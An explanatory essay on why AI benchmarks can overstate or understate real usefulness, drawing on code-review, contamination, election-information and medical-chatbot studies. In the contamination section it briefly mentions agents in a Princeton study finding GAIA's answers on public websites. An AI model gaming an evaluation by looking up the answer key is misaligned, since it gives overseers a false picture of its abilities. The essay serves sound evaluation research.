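Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-attempt score came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half from prompts it failed only sometimes. Nearly three-quarters of wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image. The top nine models passed all 16 attempts on 83% to 97% of the text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images.

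These figures overstate how often current models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on their panel had already failed. The tasks weren't trivial for people either. Human volunteers without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, a lower score than the best models achieved, even after the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three in four people solved. The test does show that even the strongest models still can't be trusted with some elementary tasks, mostly visual ones.

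It also shows how hard it is to write a test without flaws. After the human check, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families and discarded 115, for reasons including ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key and problems with the automatic grader.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Programming benchmarks usually use automated tests to grade a model's code. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes real problems reported in open-source software and runs tests to see whether a model's change fixes them. The maintainers of that software also expect code that follows the project's conventions, isn't needlessly long and doesn't break anything else.

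In March 2026, METR compared the two standards. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. In the main analysis, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the automated tests.

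Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. If 60% of a model's changes pass the tests and the maintainers would accept 25%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 25/68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below the test pass rate. The average gap in the study was 35 points before this adjustment and 24 after it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

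The 68% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the figure runs from about 54% to 82%, which puts the adjusted rate in the example between 31% and 46%. The gap could therefore be considerably smaller or larger than 23 points, but it would not disappear.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Someone who wants a script to run once can ignore poor style but not these other faults, so how much the automated score overstates success depends on who is using the code.

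METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. METR's evidence that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores is much weaker, because the difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were state of the art at release.

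Newer models get nearly perfect scores on some tests of this kind. Scale Labs' leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro V2, a harder set of software tasks, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%. Scores this close to 100% can't show which model's code a maintainer would prefer.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model may have already seen a test question, even one that looks just like a real request. Contamination occurs when test items or their answers leak into training data, typically because someone posted them online and a developer later collected that part of the web. The model may then recall answers that it couldn't work out. If 30% of a benchmark has leaked, and a model gets all of that part right but only 80% of the rest, it scores 86%, even though it gets only 80% of users' new questions right.

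One way to look for contamination is to compare published questions with new ones of the same kind. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) did this for statics, the mechanics of structures at rest, using 98 textbook problems and 102 original ones. Ten of the 13 models did better on the textbook problems, but the median gap was only 1.8 points.

For a single model with 90% accuracy, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points between two sets of this size. The difference was in the same direction for 10 of the 13 models, which hints at a small real effect, but the textbook problems may have been a little easier. Either way, memorised answers can't have added much to most of these scores.

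That is reassuring for statics problems, but it doesn't rule out leaks in other benchmarks, whose questions and answers may circulate far more widely. Answers can also leak during the test, as when agents in the Princeton study found GAIA's answers on public websites.

### What voters asked, and through which door

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Its researchers took common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

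The choice of chatbot made more difference than the choice of question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. In Spanish, 32% of voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

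McQue (2026) covered the study for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the researchers had done some of their work through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model directly. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

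The objection is plausible in principle. A chatbot on a website is a model plus hidden instructions, safeguards and often a search tool, while the API may supply only the model. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes an earlier test in which the same model gave three different answers depending on how it was accessed. Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

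Search matters especially for deadlines, which change from one election to the next. The models tested on SimpleQA Verified missed many questions without tools but were nearly perfect with them. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of a set of questions about the midterms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. If Claude searched that often in the voting test, missing searches could explain at most eight percentage points of its error rate of about 33%, and most of its errors would have occurred even though it searched. If Claude ran without search, the test measured a different product from the one voters use.

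Researchers could settle this by sending the same questions through both routes on the same day and grading the answers without knowing which route each came from. They would need a little over 300 answers from each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 33% to 23%. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the one-in-three figure for Claude is less certain than the broader finding that chatbots gave voters a noticeable number of wrong answers.

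Autocomplete suggestions are real queries, but people typed them into a search engine. With a chatbot, they may write longer sentences or follow up when an answer looks odd.

### The patient in the middle

Even a model that answers well may not help if people leave out important details or pick the wrong part of its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten illness descriptions, written as if the illness were their own. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

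The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave each description directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
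| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

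The table shows two separate losses. The first, from about 95% to under 70%, occurred because the model had less information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The second, from under 70% to about a third, occurred between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants finally named, 39% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

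The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 94.9% for the models alone to about a third with users probably overstates how much accuracy was lost. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because models and participants both had to choose one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this measure, and participants using them scored at least 12 points lower. The control group's results show that the chatbots brought no benefit to offset this loss.

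Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a trial, both failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they found different cases easy than people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and illness, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose wrongly. Many tests of conversations and agents rely on simulated users like these.

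Nobody in the trial was really ill, and someone with chest pain might take more care over the conversation, or less. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would help people more or would only do better on exams. Models might help more if they noticed what the user had left out. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether agents recognise missing information and ask for it. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3 on it, and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7. The benchmark tests agents doing tasks rather than chatbots talking to patients, but the scores suggest that the first of the two losses still occurs.

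### When a benchmark understates usefulness

Benchmarks can also make models look less useful than they are. Most allow one attempt, forbid help and include tasks nobody would delegate. In practice, people check answers, try again and learn what a model is good at.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its user recognises four out of five wrong answers and asks once more after each. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the user gets a right answer 87% of the time and an unnoticed wrong one about 7% of the time. In the other 6% or so of cases, the user knows the model has failed and can do the work another way. If the model instead repeats its mistakes, retrying doesn't help, and the user gets a right answer 70% of the time, a known failure 24% of the time and an unnoticed error 6% of the time. Even then, the user isn't misled in 94% of cases, which can't be worked out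 from the 70% score alone.

The benefit depends on how reliably and how quickly the user can check the model's work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the model has the same 70% success rate. If the user can check the work reliably in ten minutes and redoes the failures, the average time is 10 + 0.3 × 60, or 28 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. In a METR study of AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with the tools than without them, although the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

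Bean and colleagues' participants, by contrast, lacked the medical knowledge needed to check a diagnosis. A few steered the conversation away from a mistake, but most couldn't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. So benchmarks are most likely to understate a model's usefulness when the user is an expert or the answer is easy to test, as with a program or a train time, and most likely to overstate it when people turn to the model because they can't judge for themselves.

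### Getting closer to real use

Evaluators can check each of the four premises, though doing so usually makes the test smaller or slower. They can have people verify the answer key for a random sample of questions, including ones that every model gets right, which would catch the mistakes that Vendrow and colleagues' method misses. They can limit contamination by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and withheld the rest.

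Companies can draw test inputs from real conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Companies can use counts like these to decide which requests to test and how much weight to give each in the total score.

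Samples of real conversations don't show how often the answers were right, because there is no answer key and someone has to grade them. Even large samples also contain few examples of any rare request. A request that makes up 0.01% of conversations appears about 25 times in 250,000. If all 25 answers were good, a failure rate of up to 11% would still be plausible. Outsiders usually can't see such conversations, which is why the voting study used questions from a search engine.

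Evaluators should also test the product that people use, with its search tool and hidden instructions in place, and record the date and how they accessed it. The dispute over Claude's voting answers would have been much easier to resolve if every answer had come from the public website.

There is no good substitute for a field trial, in which real users do real or realistic tasks, for measuring how people use a model. A control group is essential. Without one, Bean and colleagues would have found that people with chatbots did badly, but not that people with a search engine did better. They recommend starting with written scenarios, as they did, and moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed on those. Such trials are slow. They collected their data in the autumn of 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. Developers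 could shorten the delay by running smaller trials before each release.

Finally, a report of failures should separate them by the harm they could do. In the voting test, the rates amount to 139 faulty answers per 1,000, of which 59 could have led somebody to lose their vote and 80 probably wouldn't have. Bean and colleagues likewise separated participants who overestimated how urgent an illness was from those who underestimated it. Staying at home with a bleed around the brain can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes a few hours. Participants in every group, including the one without a chatbot, tended to underestimate the urgency.
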